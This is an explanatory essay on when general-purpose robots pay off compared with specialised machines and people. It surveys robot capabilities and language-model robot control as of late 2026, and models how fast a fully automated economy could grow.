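Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but can make up for some of this by working 20 hours a day. In the example, the general robot replaces 1,000 hours of human work a year. At a fifth of human speed, it needs 5,000 hours to do that work. It can work 7,300 hours a year, so it still pays for itself in two years, ignoring the extra electricity and wear. At a tenth of human speed, it could replace only 730 hours of human work a year and would take about 2.7 years to pay for itself.

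Being able to work long hours helps a robot with many skills only if the work can wait. It can mop a café at three in the morning, but the tables need clearing at lunchtime, when the dishes need washing too. Several robots with one skill each could clear tables and wash dishes at the same time.

Low speed also gives specialised machines an advantage on large tasks. At a fifth of human speed, one general robot can replace at most 1,460 hours of human work a year. A task that takes people 5,000 hours a year would need four of these robots, which would cost $120,000 plus set-up, compared with $100,000 for a specialised installation. At human speed, one general robot could do the task.

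Unreliability can do more damage than slowness. Suppose the robot completes an hour's worth of work successfully with probability $p$, and each failure costs $c$ and leaves a person to do the work after all. The average saving per hour is then

$$pv - (1-p)c$$

The table shows how many hours per year each of the ten tasks would need if a failure costs $60 (for clearing up a mess, say) or $500 (for a spoiled batch of food).

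| Success rate | Failure costs $60 | Failure costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 104 | 135 |
| 95% | 125 | Never pays |
| 90% | 167 | Never pays |
| 75% | Never pays | Never pays |

The same robot might therefore be worth buying to carry towels but not to cook. An owner can leave the risky tasks to people, but that spreads the robot's cost over fewer tasks.

### When most of a job saves little

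In the example so far, every hour of work a robot takes over saves $20. But an employer saves that money only if it can pay for fewer hours, and most people work in shifts. A small hotel might have one night porter, who carries luggage, mops the lobby, sets out breakfast and deals with late arrivals. A mopping robot may save the hotel nothing, because somebody still has to be there when a guest arrives at 2 a.m. Robots for the luggage and the breakfast would not change this. Once a machine could deal with the guests as well, the hotel would save the whole wage.

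Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, makes the same argument about investment. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm has much more reason to pay when that task is the only one left in the job than when a person would still have to do 19 others. Imas therefore expects firms to try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks. He worries about long-haul truck drivers, whose main task is driving the truck safely from one place to another. A robot with one skill could be enough for a job like that, while having many skills matters more for the work of porters, cleaners and care assistants.

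Larger employers have other ways to save wages before machines can do everything. If a resort's ten night porters each spend a tenth of their time on guests, and robots do the rest of their work, one porter might be able to look after all the guests. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, alerts a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item, and one person can presumably help many arms. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that firms can redraw jobs after automation. The small hotel might give its porter the bookkeeping and employ fewer people by day. Automating most of a job therefore saves least where one person has to stay on site and has nothing else useful to do.

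### Tasks that multiply

The hotel could at least sell a room with a badly mopped lobby. In other kinds of work, one bad step can ruin everything else. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of such work and named it after the seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)nB$$

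$k$ is capital, $\alpha$ measures how strongly output depends on it, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is done perfectly. The important term is $q_i$, the average share of the product's full value that remains after task $i$. A $q$ of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or a flaw that always reduces its value by 5%. Because the $q_i$ are multiplied together, ten tasks done at 0.99 preserve about 90% of the value, while ten done at 0.95 preserve only about 60%. Kremer also assumes that hiring more workers can't make up for lower skill, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

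Because the model multiplies the quality of each task, careful firms have a reason to refuse a mediocre robot. If people do nine tasks at 0.99 quality and a robot does the tenth at 0.8, the product keeps only 73% of its value. But multiplication also makes improvements in a general robot unusually valuable. Raising its quality from 0.95 to 0.99 on all ten tasks would increase output by about half.

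Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to the tasks within one person's job. A worker has $h$ hours to divide among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each is $a$ times the hours spent on it. When machines take over $k$ tasks at quality $\theta$, the worker can spend longer on the others. In the version that Imas sets out, output rises if

$$\theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k} > \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n$$

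If a machine took over one task in a ten-task job, output would rise even if the machine did that task at 39% of the worker's old quality, because the worker would have 11% more time for each of the other nine. A machine that took over nine tasks would need to reach 77% on each, and one that took over all ten would have to match the worker. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's pay. Gans and Goldfarb argue that common estimates of job losses, which add up tasks one at a time, are too high when tasks depend on each other.

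The assumption that quality rises in proportion to the time spent fits a lawyer's work better than a porter's. Mopping a floor for twice as long does not make it twice as clean. In much physical work, extra time probably improves quality only a little, so a robot would have to come closer to human quality from the start.

Gans and Goldfarb also found that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so firms may need to automate several tasks together even when the machines improve gradually. Sales of general robots could therefore stay low for years while their skills improve, then rise quickly once the robots can do enough of a job. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds a similar turning point in the value of labour. Better machines raise the value of a person's work while one essential part of a task still needs a person, but lower it once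 machines can do every part.

### Jobs that are hard to take apart

A firm that uses narrow robots also has to pass work back and forth between them and people. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on a job depends on how much it costs to separate the job's tasks. If separating them costs little (a weak bundle), a machine can take one task and leave the person with a narrower job. If it costs a lot (a strong bundle), the machine helps with a task but the person remains in charge of the whole job.

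In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, Garicano describes what makes a bundle of tasks strong. Sometimes nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. Sometimes doing one task makes a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. And when several contributors produce a result together, it can be hard to work out who is responsible if it goes wrong.

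A care assistant, for example, doesn't know on arrival whether her client will need help showering or picking up a dropped glass. While she helps him dress, she may notice that he is more confused than yesterday. If he falls while a robot is lifting him and she is steadying him, his family will want to know whose fault it was. A lifting robot could reduce the strain on her back without reducing the hours she has to work. A robot that could do everything she does would avoid handovers between robot and assistant, though the family would still need someone to hold responsible.

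Avoiding handovers can justify using a robot even for a step that a person does better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows this for AI in general, using a model in which AI carries out neighbouring steps as a "chain". For example, suppose a hotel robot can take sheets from the dryer, fold them and put them on a shelf, but its folding costs 50 cents more per load than a person's. If each handover costs 40 cents, bringing in a person to fold adds two handovers, or 80 cents, so the hotel saves 30 cents per load by letting the robot fold. A robot that can do three neighbouring steps may therefore be worth more than one that can do five unconnected steps.

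General robots might also weaken a protection that many jobs have against software. In Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano expects most careers to survive because they combine cognitive work with social, physical and relational tasks. A capable robot would remove the physical part of that protection. Even if a language model can already write a building inspector's reports, the inspector is harder to replace while only a person can climb into the roof.

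### Have factories already divided up the work?

Rivière and Denain describe the view that more dexterous robots would be useful in manufacturing but not transformative, though they set no numerical threshold for "transformative" here. On this view, factories have already made the easy savings by dividing their work into specialised tasks for narrow machines and cognitive tasks for people, leaving few tasks that need skilled hands.

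This argument is persuasive for a car body shop, where robots already do the welding, but it is weaker even for some other large factories. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, has deployed humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, a job that is hard to automate because the attached cables twist and sag. CATL would have had little reason to do this if narrow machines already handled every such task.

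The view fits small manufacturers worse. *The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America's small and mid-sized factories*, a 2021 Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, describes a study in which MIT researchers visited 34 US manufacturers with 500 employees or fewer. Only one had bought many robots in the previous five years, using money from a Japanese multinational that had acquired it. Small and medium-sized firms employed 43% of US manufacturing workers, according to the report. *Manufacturing Has Weathered COVID-19 Better Than Anticipated*, on Engineering.com, explains that most of these firms make many products in small numbers, and that most robots are too inflexible for this. If the fixed-cost argument is right, such firms should gain the most from general robots.

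However, engineers have been trying to bring robots to these firms for some time. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *11 reasons robots struggle to scale in high-mix manufacturing*, reports that a decade of impressive demonstrations has led to very few deployments. Small firms also struggle to find people who can program and maintain robots. A robot that learned from demonstrations would reduce the need for programmers, but someone would still have to fix it when it drops a part.

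### Building sites and homes

Construction firms pay the set-up cost again at every new site. If bringing in and adjusting a bricklaying robot costs $5,000, and it saves 200 hours of work at $20 an hour, the firm loses $1,000. A robot that could lay bricks, carry plasterboard and clear rubble would spread the cost of one trip across all three jobs. Rivière and Denain consider construction potentially transformative because skilled workers are scarce and productivity has barely grown in decades. They also think it is harder to automate than factory work, since a site changes every day. But they say automating even single steps would be major progress, so narrow robots could deliver some of the gain.

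Generality may matter most at home, where nearly every task is small. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs $4,000 a year. If it only folds laundry and saves its owner two hours a week, each hour saved costs about $38. If it does all the housework for a couple who each spend an hour a day on it, the cost falls to about $5.50 an hour. The problem of the last task also mostly disappears, because nobody at home works a paid shift, so a robot that does only the dishes frees that time at once. Speed also matters less because the robot can work while its owners are out. Rivière and Denain expect a large market at around $20,000 for a robot that can fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability.

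Narrow robots will still do some household work. People already spend about $10 billion a year on robots that clean floors or mow lawns. A general robot has to be worth its price for the chores those cheaper machines don't do.

### Changing the workplace instead

An employer can also change the work to suit narrow machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that production demands dexterity partly because people designed it for human hands. A robot does not need to grip a drill if an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm. Imas mentions "dark warehouses", which are designed for machines from the start and run with very few people. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that standardised interfaces can lead firms to reorganise jobs abruptly. In a warehouse, standard bins could be such an interface, since any machine that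 can handle the bin can take over from the machine before it.

This weakens the case for general robots wherever the volume is high enough. But redesign is another fixed cost. If labor costs $20 an hour, a $5 million conversion would have to replace 125,000 hours of work a year, or about 62 full-time jobs, to pay for itself in two years. A parcel company can have that many jobs in one building, but a joinery with 12 employees is far too small, and few people would rebuild their kitchen to suit a dishwashing arm.

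Redesigning a building around machines that can do only one thing, such as conveyors, can also make later changes more expensive. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors with robots at its largest fulfilment centre, which handles nearly half of its national online orders. The company no longer needed conveyors once the machines could navigate on their own.

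## What can robots do reliably at the end of 2026?

Robots can reliably travel through places that suit them, and in warehouses they can pick up and move goods. They can sometimes fold clothes, load dishwashers and tie knots, but they usually work slowly and fail too often to be left unsupervised. General-purpose language models became much better at controlling robot arms in the autumn of 2026, so any assessment from the start of the year is already partly out of date.

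### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in industry, in homes and in navigation. For each task they looked for the best robot of any shape, leaving out machines that follow a script or have a person steering them. They asked how often the robot succeeds, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs and needs in order to run, and how well its skills transfer. They then put the task at one of five stages:

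- Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in the lab: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, safely and well enough to be worth the money.

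| Task | Stage | Best results in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking goods of varying weight and fragility | Production | Over 99% success in warehouses |
| Underwater inspection | Production | Several years of commercial use |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Paying customers in a few small zones |
| Carrying a person through a large building | Pilot | Self-driving wheelchairs at Narita Airport |
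| Sorting packages | Validated in the lab | About 95% accuracy at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Worked in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits | Keys, earphones and shoelaces, with no transfer |
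| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Rigid plugs into open ports, 27 seconds each |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded a dishwasher, but not with small cutlery |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a bag out, about ten times slower than a person |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Watered some plants and some of the floor |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat that people had already cut |
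| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Held planks while a person drove the screws |

Only four of the 14 tasks had left the laboratory, and three of those are mostly navigation. Rivière and Denain explain that robots can navigate despite small errors. A robot that crosses a room 10 cm off course still arrives, but one that reaches 10 cm to the left of a glass misses it or knocks it over. Driverless vehicles fit the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes them as a notable exception to robots' struggles in unstructured environments, with mass-scale deployment and promising early safety records. Caterpillar and Komatsu also have thousands of driverless trucks at work in remote mines.

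A success rate of 95% sounds high, but a warehouse manager cares about how many packages a robot handles between mistakes. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is 20 packages at 95%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. On a line that carries 1,000 packages an hour, a 95% robot leaves 50 for somebody to put right. At a minute each, that is nearly a full-time job. The figure of 95% comes from a one-hour demonstration by Figure's humanoid, which was also about four times slower than an average worker. For warehouse picking, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability is over 99% and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan works at close to human speed, but it stands in an area without people and can barely move from its spot. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes, seems to be faster than people, though an employee has to bring it to the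 container first.

Robots have done some very delicate tasks, but almost always with objects they had practised on. A Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key at about a fifth of human speed. It oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. ByteDance's robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time. Google DeepMind's robot laced shoes 70% of the time in an easy version of the task, after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time in a messier version, after 3,000. A robot that can open only one lock probably has few customers, and a factory that needed the same key turned all day would do better with a machine built for the purpose.

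Laundry and tidying came closest to household use, because Physical Intelligence had shown both in homes that were new to the robot. Even there, the robot took about 20 times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Cooking had the widest gap between the videos and the actual job. A pair of robot arms called Zippy grills meat for professional chefs at about 60% of human speed, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe from a few examples. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's index. That figure and the 95% for T-shirts can both be right, because Physical Intelligence chose the T-shirt task, while a household robot would have to do whatever tasks the home requires.

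The table also makes robots look more capable than any one of them is, because it lists the best machine for each task. No single robot could do everything in the table, or even everything in the kitchen row, where Figure's humanoid loaded the dishwasher and Physical Intelligence's arms wiped the counters.

### Videos, company figures and outside tests

Most of what the public knows about robots comes from the companies that make them. An edited video is the weakest kind of evidence. SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case changes speed, so a viewer can't tell how long the job took. 1X showed Neo, its $20,000 home robot, watering plants, but Rivière and Denain thought a person was probably controlling it. Figure's uncut, hour-long video of a robot sorting packages is more convincing because it shows the robot's fumbles, although Figure picked the packages and nobody tested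 the robot on other kinds.

An accurately reported perfect score can also mislead buyers. In ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6*, a robotics club at ETH Zurich tested one of NVIDIA's robot models on picking up a Coke can in simulation. The released version failed all 20 attempts, but after fine-tuning on recordings from the same type of robot, the model succeeded in all 20. The experiment gives no reason to expect that the fine-tuned model could pick up a can of soup in another kitchen, though someone who read only the second result might assume it could.

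Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.7}$ and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, both released after the February assessment, strengthen the case for transfer, but the two companies chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves. Independent testing is rare because it requires real robots and someone to reset the objects after every attempt. Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, a profile of a start-up that sells robot testing, claims that "no one actually knows how good anyone else is". Robocurve has a commercial reason to think so, but the problem is real. Public rankings also have weaknesses. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to judge pairs of robot policies for RoboArena, a shared ranking, often didn't complete their assigned evaluations.

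### Language models take the controls

Outside testing increased in September 2026, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra. Berman and colleagues had found that earlier language models completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks when they controlled a robot arm directly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, with 50 attempts at each and no training on any of them. At every turn, Astra received three camera images and the position of the arms, and replied with a target position for a gripper. Ordinary software then calculated the joint movements.

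Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time on average, ahead of all 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which managed 19.3%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Astra had a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised policies did not. Two other language models stayed below 2% with the same software, so the software can't explain Astra's result. The averages hide how differently Astra and the specialised policies performed:

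| RoboDojo task | Astra | Best specialised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra mostly did well when the hard part was working out what to do. In a mahjong task, it could identify the tile that matched its opponent's play but never completed the task, while one specialised policy succeeded 90% of the time. When building a tower, it knocked over the standing blocks while reaching for the next one.

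Tests on real arms showed the same split. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on Astra's first weeks, describes a test in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra could reliably pick up objects and put them down, but it succeeded in only 40% of real-world attempts overall, failed some tasks completely and sometimes chose unsafe grips. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on real robots, some of Astra's movements damaged the equipment.

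These results were out of date within two months. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests AI models on 16 tasks using real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task and people marking the errors. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6% in September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 41.2% in November. With 480 attempts, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gain. The new model was the first AI in this test to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do 143 times.

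Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a broader job, controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice rounds per task, could keep its notes and code, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra always succeeded at playing a tune on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at two chores that matter more to a household than playing the piano. In 90 attempts, all the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

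The models are also slow and expensive. Williams notes that Astra has to pause for seconds at a time before each movement, and a Yale researcher told him that it was "not very useful" at present. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) puts the cost at about $5 per attempt in tests at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports a lower figure from Robocurve, $0.94 per run on basic tasks. At $20 an hour, $0.94 pays for just under three minutes of a person's work, which is more time than a person needs to put a block in a bowl.

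Failures quickly raise the cost of a finished task. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each finished task costs $c/p$. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot policies, found that the best language model finished about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a set of real robots. Each finished task took about 30 minutes and $115, mostly spent on the nine failures, since a single attempt took about three minutes and $12. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten if progress continued for a year at the pace since September, though three months is a short period on which to base a year's projection. Even if it were no faster, a more reliable model would be far cheaper per finished task.

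Engineers can already reduce token use by letting a specialised policy make some of the movements. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) combined Astra with $\pi_{0.5}$ and got 48% success on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. The combination used 625 million tokens over 50 attempts, compared with 1.13 billion for Astra alone. The combination still used more than 12 million tokens per attempt.

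It is unclear how much of these language models' skill at controlling robots comes from general training. Playground compared each model's robot rating with its coding test scores, because a model that controls a robot by writing code should be about as good at robot control as at coding. That held for most models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did much better with robots than their coding scores predicted. Playground believes their developers have begun training them specifically for robots, though its public results can't confirm this. If Playground is right, the newest models are weaker evidence that general training is enough to learn robot control, though this may not matter to customers.

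### Robots with paying customers

A customer's continued payment is good evidence that a robot works, at least for that customer's version of the task. DYNA Robotics has some of the best evidence outside warehouses. Its robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five bad folds. According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA's robots then folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the required quality. Towels vary much less in shape than a family's laundry.

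Humanoids have a much more limited record. Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit has worked for customers longer than most, listed its shares in the United States in November 2026 and so had to publish its accounts. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), on an investment site, reports that Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of the year, with no robot sales. Customers had committed to using Digit at nine facilities, but Agility's flagship customer had only three robots. A single related party has ordered 1,000 robots, worth $300 million, for delivery in 2027.

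New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026) credits Digit with moving more than 100,000 totes, or storage boxes, under a paid contract with the logistics company GXO. A person who took a minute per tote would need about 1,700 hours to move that many, which is less than one employee works in a year. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO now plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years if trials succeed.

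Shipments are a poor guide to how much useful work robots do. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a market researcher's count of over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues accounting for most of the latest growth. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, found in October that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms. The founder of LinkerBot estimated that of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, at most a few thousand were working, and that buyers had wanted most of the others for entertainment. Even a robot with a paying customer, such as one that greets theme park visitors, may need little manual skill.

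The more promising deployments often use robots that look less like people. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has built its own 62-billion-parameter robot model and runs it on 500 robots. CATL's humanoids, which plug in batteries, are an exception if they work at human speed with 99% reliability, as the company claims.

### Can a robot be dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous by watching people work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks described an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in a few seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled and took about four times as long, although she could see as well as before.

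Video doesn't record what those receptors sense. A film of someone unscrewing a jar shows where her fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or the slight slip that made her tighten her grip. Brooks pointed out that speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already had good ways to record sound and pictures. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so even a million hours of video would lack the most useful information.

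The best reply to Brooks comes from Benjie Holson, a roboticist who had expected him to be right. Holson set household challenges called the Robot Olympics, partly to force companies to move beyond cameras and simple grippers. He assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence did both with vision alone, and Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. A camera can detect some of what fingers feel, because a soft object bends when a gripper squeezes it and a slipping object moves.

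However, the company's robots succeeded at the Olympic tasks only about half the time. Vision may be enough to do a delicate job but not to do it dependably, and Brooks's argument still holds if it is about dependable work. Vulcan, one of the few robots that handles fragile goods commercially, has force sensors, and Amazon introduced it as its first robot with a sense of touch. The two approaches might also be combined. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra readings from touch sensors, and it used them to correct its movements. If general models can learn to use whatever sensors a robot has, the remaining obstacle would be building hands that feel enough and don't wear out.

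### A hundred thousand years of practice

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have nothing comparable to learn from, because the internet contains very few recordings of motor commands.

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. Toyota's researchers trained their general model on 1,700 hours, or about ten weeks. Generalist, a robotics company, reported in late 2025 that it had 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week. At that rate, it would need almost 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure. Paying people $40 an hour to record the rest by teleoperation would cost around $35 billion. The largest AI companies spend more than that on data centres, so someone confident of the result might pay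 it.

Goldberg doubted that the cheaper sources of data, simulation and video, would fill the gap. Simulation has worked very well for walking and acrobatics, but simulators are bad at predicting what happens when a hand touches a soft or slippery object. Video is plentiful, but a robot can't easily recover three-dimensional movements from it, let alone forces. He recommended that engineers use conventional methods to build robots good enough to sell, and let them collect data while they work. Warehouse-picking robots already do this, but the data they collect is limited to warehouse work.

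In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki is more hopeful about combining the data sources, because simulation, internet video, recordings from cameras people wear while they work, and teleoperation could each supply something the others lack. Companies are testing several versions of this. SkildAI trains its models on huge numbers of simulated robots, while 1X starts with a model that generates video and derives the robot's actions from it. Rintamaki thought robots might handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026, but they have not reached that level. GPT-6.2 Astra's 41% on XDOF's tasks, with pauses, probably better reflects what general models can do.

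A stronger reply is that systems built on language models may need far less robot data than Goldberg's comparison implies. A system that has learned from text what a dishwasher is and that plates go in upright has less to learn from robot data. Astra's scores on tasks that involve reading, counting and following instructions support this, but its scores on pouring and insertion support Goldberg, because text teaches those skills least. Specialised policies, which learn from recordings of robots, did much better at them.

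A language model that could learn a movement by watching it once would be useful. 机器之心 reports that a researcher showed Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra then did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 340 pairs of tasks and scenes and found that a single demonstration gave no overall improvement. The two results are compatible, but the larger test is a better guide to what an owner should expect.

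Language models could also help produce the missing data. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulated environments and generate training examples. This could help even if Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher he interviewed, is right that such models are too slow and too large to run a robot on their own.

### Which parts of a general robot agent exist?

Some robots can find their way around and others can grasp thousands of different solid objects, as long as somebody has arranged the building for them. Software can propose sensible steps for carrying out a spoken request in a room it has not seen before. It still makes mistakes, but when a task fails, the cause is now often something other than the plan.

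Robots can only partly control their contact with objects. They can push, lift and place things, and specialised policies can insert a tube or pour a drink about half the time. But robots can't yet do these tasks dependably with objects they haven't practised on, and the general models that understand the most are among the worst at them. Robots' ability to recover from problems is also partial. Astra sometimes corrects itself when something moves unexpectedly, but nobody has measured how often a robot can recover from a problem during a long household job without help.

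Robots would work faster and cost less if they failed less often. For now, a general model costs more than a person for most of the small jobs it can do, and a specialised model needs new recordings to learn many other jobs.

No single robot yet combines all of these abilities. Nobody could take a robot to an ordinary, unfamiliar house in the morning, ask it to do the dishes, do the laundry and make the beds, leave it alone until evening, and reasonably expect to find the work done and nothing broken.

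## How fast could an economy grow if robots did all its physical work?

If AI did all the cognitive work and robots did all the physical work, the output of physical goods could probably double every one to three years with existing production methods. The world economy now takes about 20 years to double. Some researchers think doublings could eventually take months or even weeks, but those estimates rely on machines that nobody has built. Robots are still far from doing all physical work.

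### Workers that a factory can make

A bakery with ten ovens and ten bakers can't double its bread by buying ten more ovens. It also needs ten more bakers, who can't be manufactured. The same limit applies to a whole economy. Owners can turn part of this year's output into more machines, but each extra machine adds less if there is nobody to run it. Rich countries have therefore had to rely on technology that makes each worker more productive. That technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023).

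A robot baker is different because a factory can make it. If robots can replace people in every task, output is

$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $K$ is capital, including robots, $L$ is the number of workers, and $B$ is what each worker produces. $A$ is what a unit of capital produces in a year, or, as Trammell and Korinek put it, how many machines a machine can build. Adding capital no longer brings diminishing returns, since the new capital can do its own work. The workers' share of output shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, though their pay may rise or fall.

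Suppose the economy makes a single good, machines that can make more machines. Let $a$ be the net output per unit of capital each year, after replacing whatever has worn out, and let $s$ be the share of that output that the owners reinvest. Capital and output then grow at the rate

$$g = s\,a \qquad \text{with a doubling time of} \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

If $100 of machines produces $70 of new machines a year and the owners reinvest all of it, the economy doubles in one year. If they reinvest half, the economy and their consumption both double in two years. These doubling times are shorter than the formula for annual growth gives, because new machines start work as soon as they are finished.

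Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. They have little reason to reinvest much more as long as there are no workers to staff the extra factories.

A sceptic in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that US growth stayed at about 2% a year through earlier technological revolutions. This is a good reason to doubt that another useful invention will change the growth rate. It is a weaker reason to doubt that robots that can replace workers completely would change it, because people still had to work alongside electricity and computers.

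### From one good to 402 industries

A real robot factory buys steel from a mill that needs electricity, and the power station needs steel and machinery. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

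The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a network of industries can grow. Suppose there are only two industries, machinery and energy. The machinery industry makes all equipment, including robots. To produce $100 of equipment a year, it needs $100 of equipment and uses $20 of energy. Supplying that energy takes another $80 of equipment, or $4 for every $1 of energy produced each year. Together, the two industries use $180 of equipment to make $100 of new equipment a year. If nothing wears out, they can grow at 100/180, or 56% a year, and double in 1.25 years.

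To sustain that rate, they must divide the new equipment between machinery and energy production in the same proportion, 100 to 80. If machinery gets more than its share, some machines will sit idle for lack of energy. If producing energy took twice as much equipment, growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years, even though energy makes up only a sixth of output.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes

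$$(I - A - D)\,v = g\,B\,v$$

$v$ lists the size of each industry, and $I$ is the identity matrix, so $Iv$ is total output. $A$ is now a table of the goods that industries use up in production, and $D$ covers replacements for worn-out equipment. The left side is therefore the output available for growth. $B$ records how much equipment each industry needs per dollar of annual output, so the right side is the new equipment required for every industry to grow at the rate $g$. For tables like these, a workable mix of industries exists at only one growth rate. This is von Neumann's maximum growth rate, and an economy must reinvest everything to reach it. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* covers a broader version, in which one activity can produce several goods.

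### Binder's calculation

Binder applied this method to the US tables for 2017, which track 402 industries, and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The first part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of the industries and adds two new ones, which supply robots and computing. Every industry keeps its 2017 methods except that machines replace the workers. Binder also counts about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, because factories depend on them.

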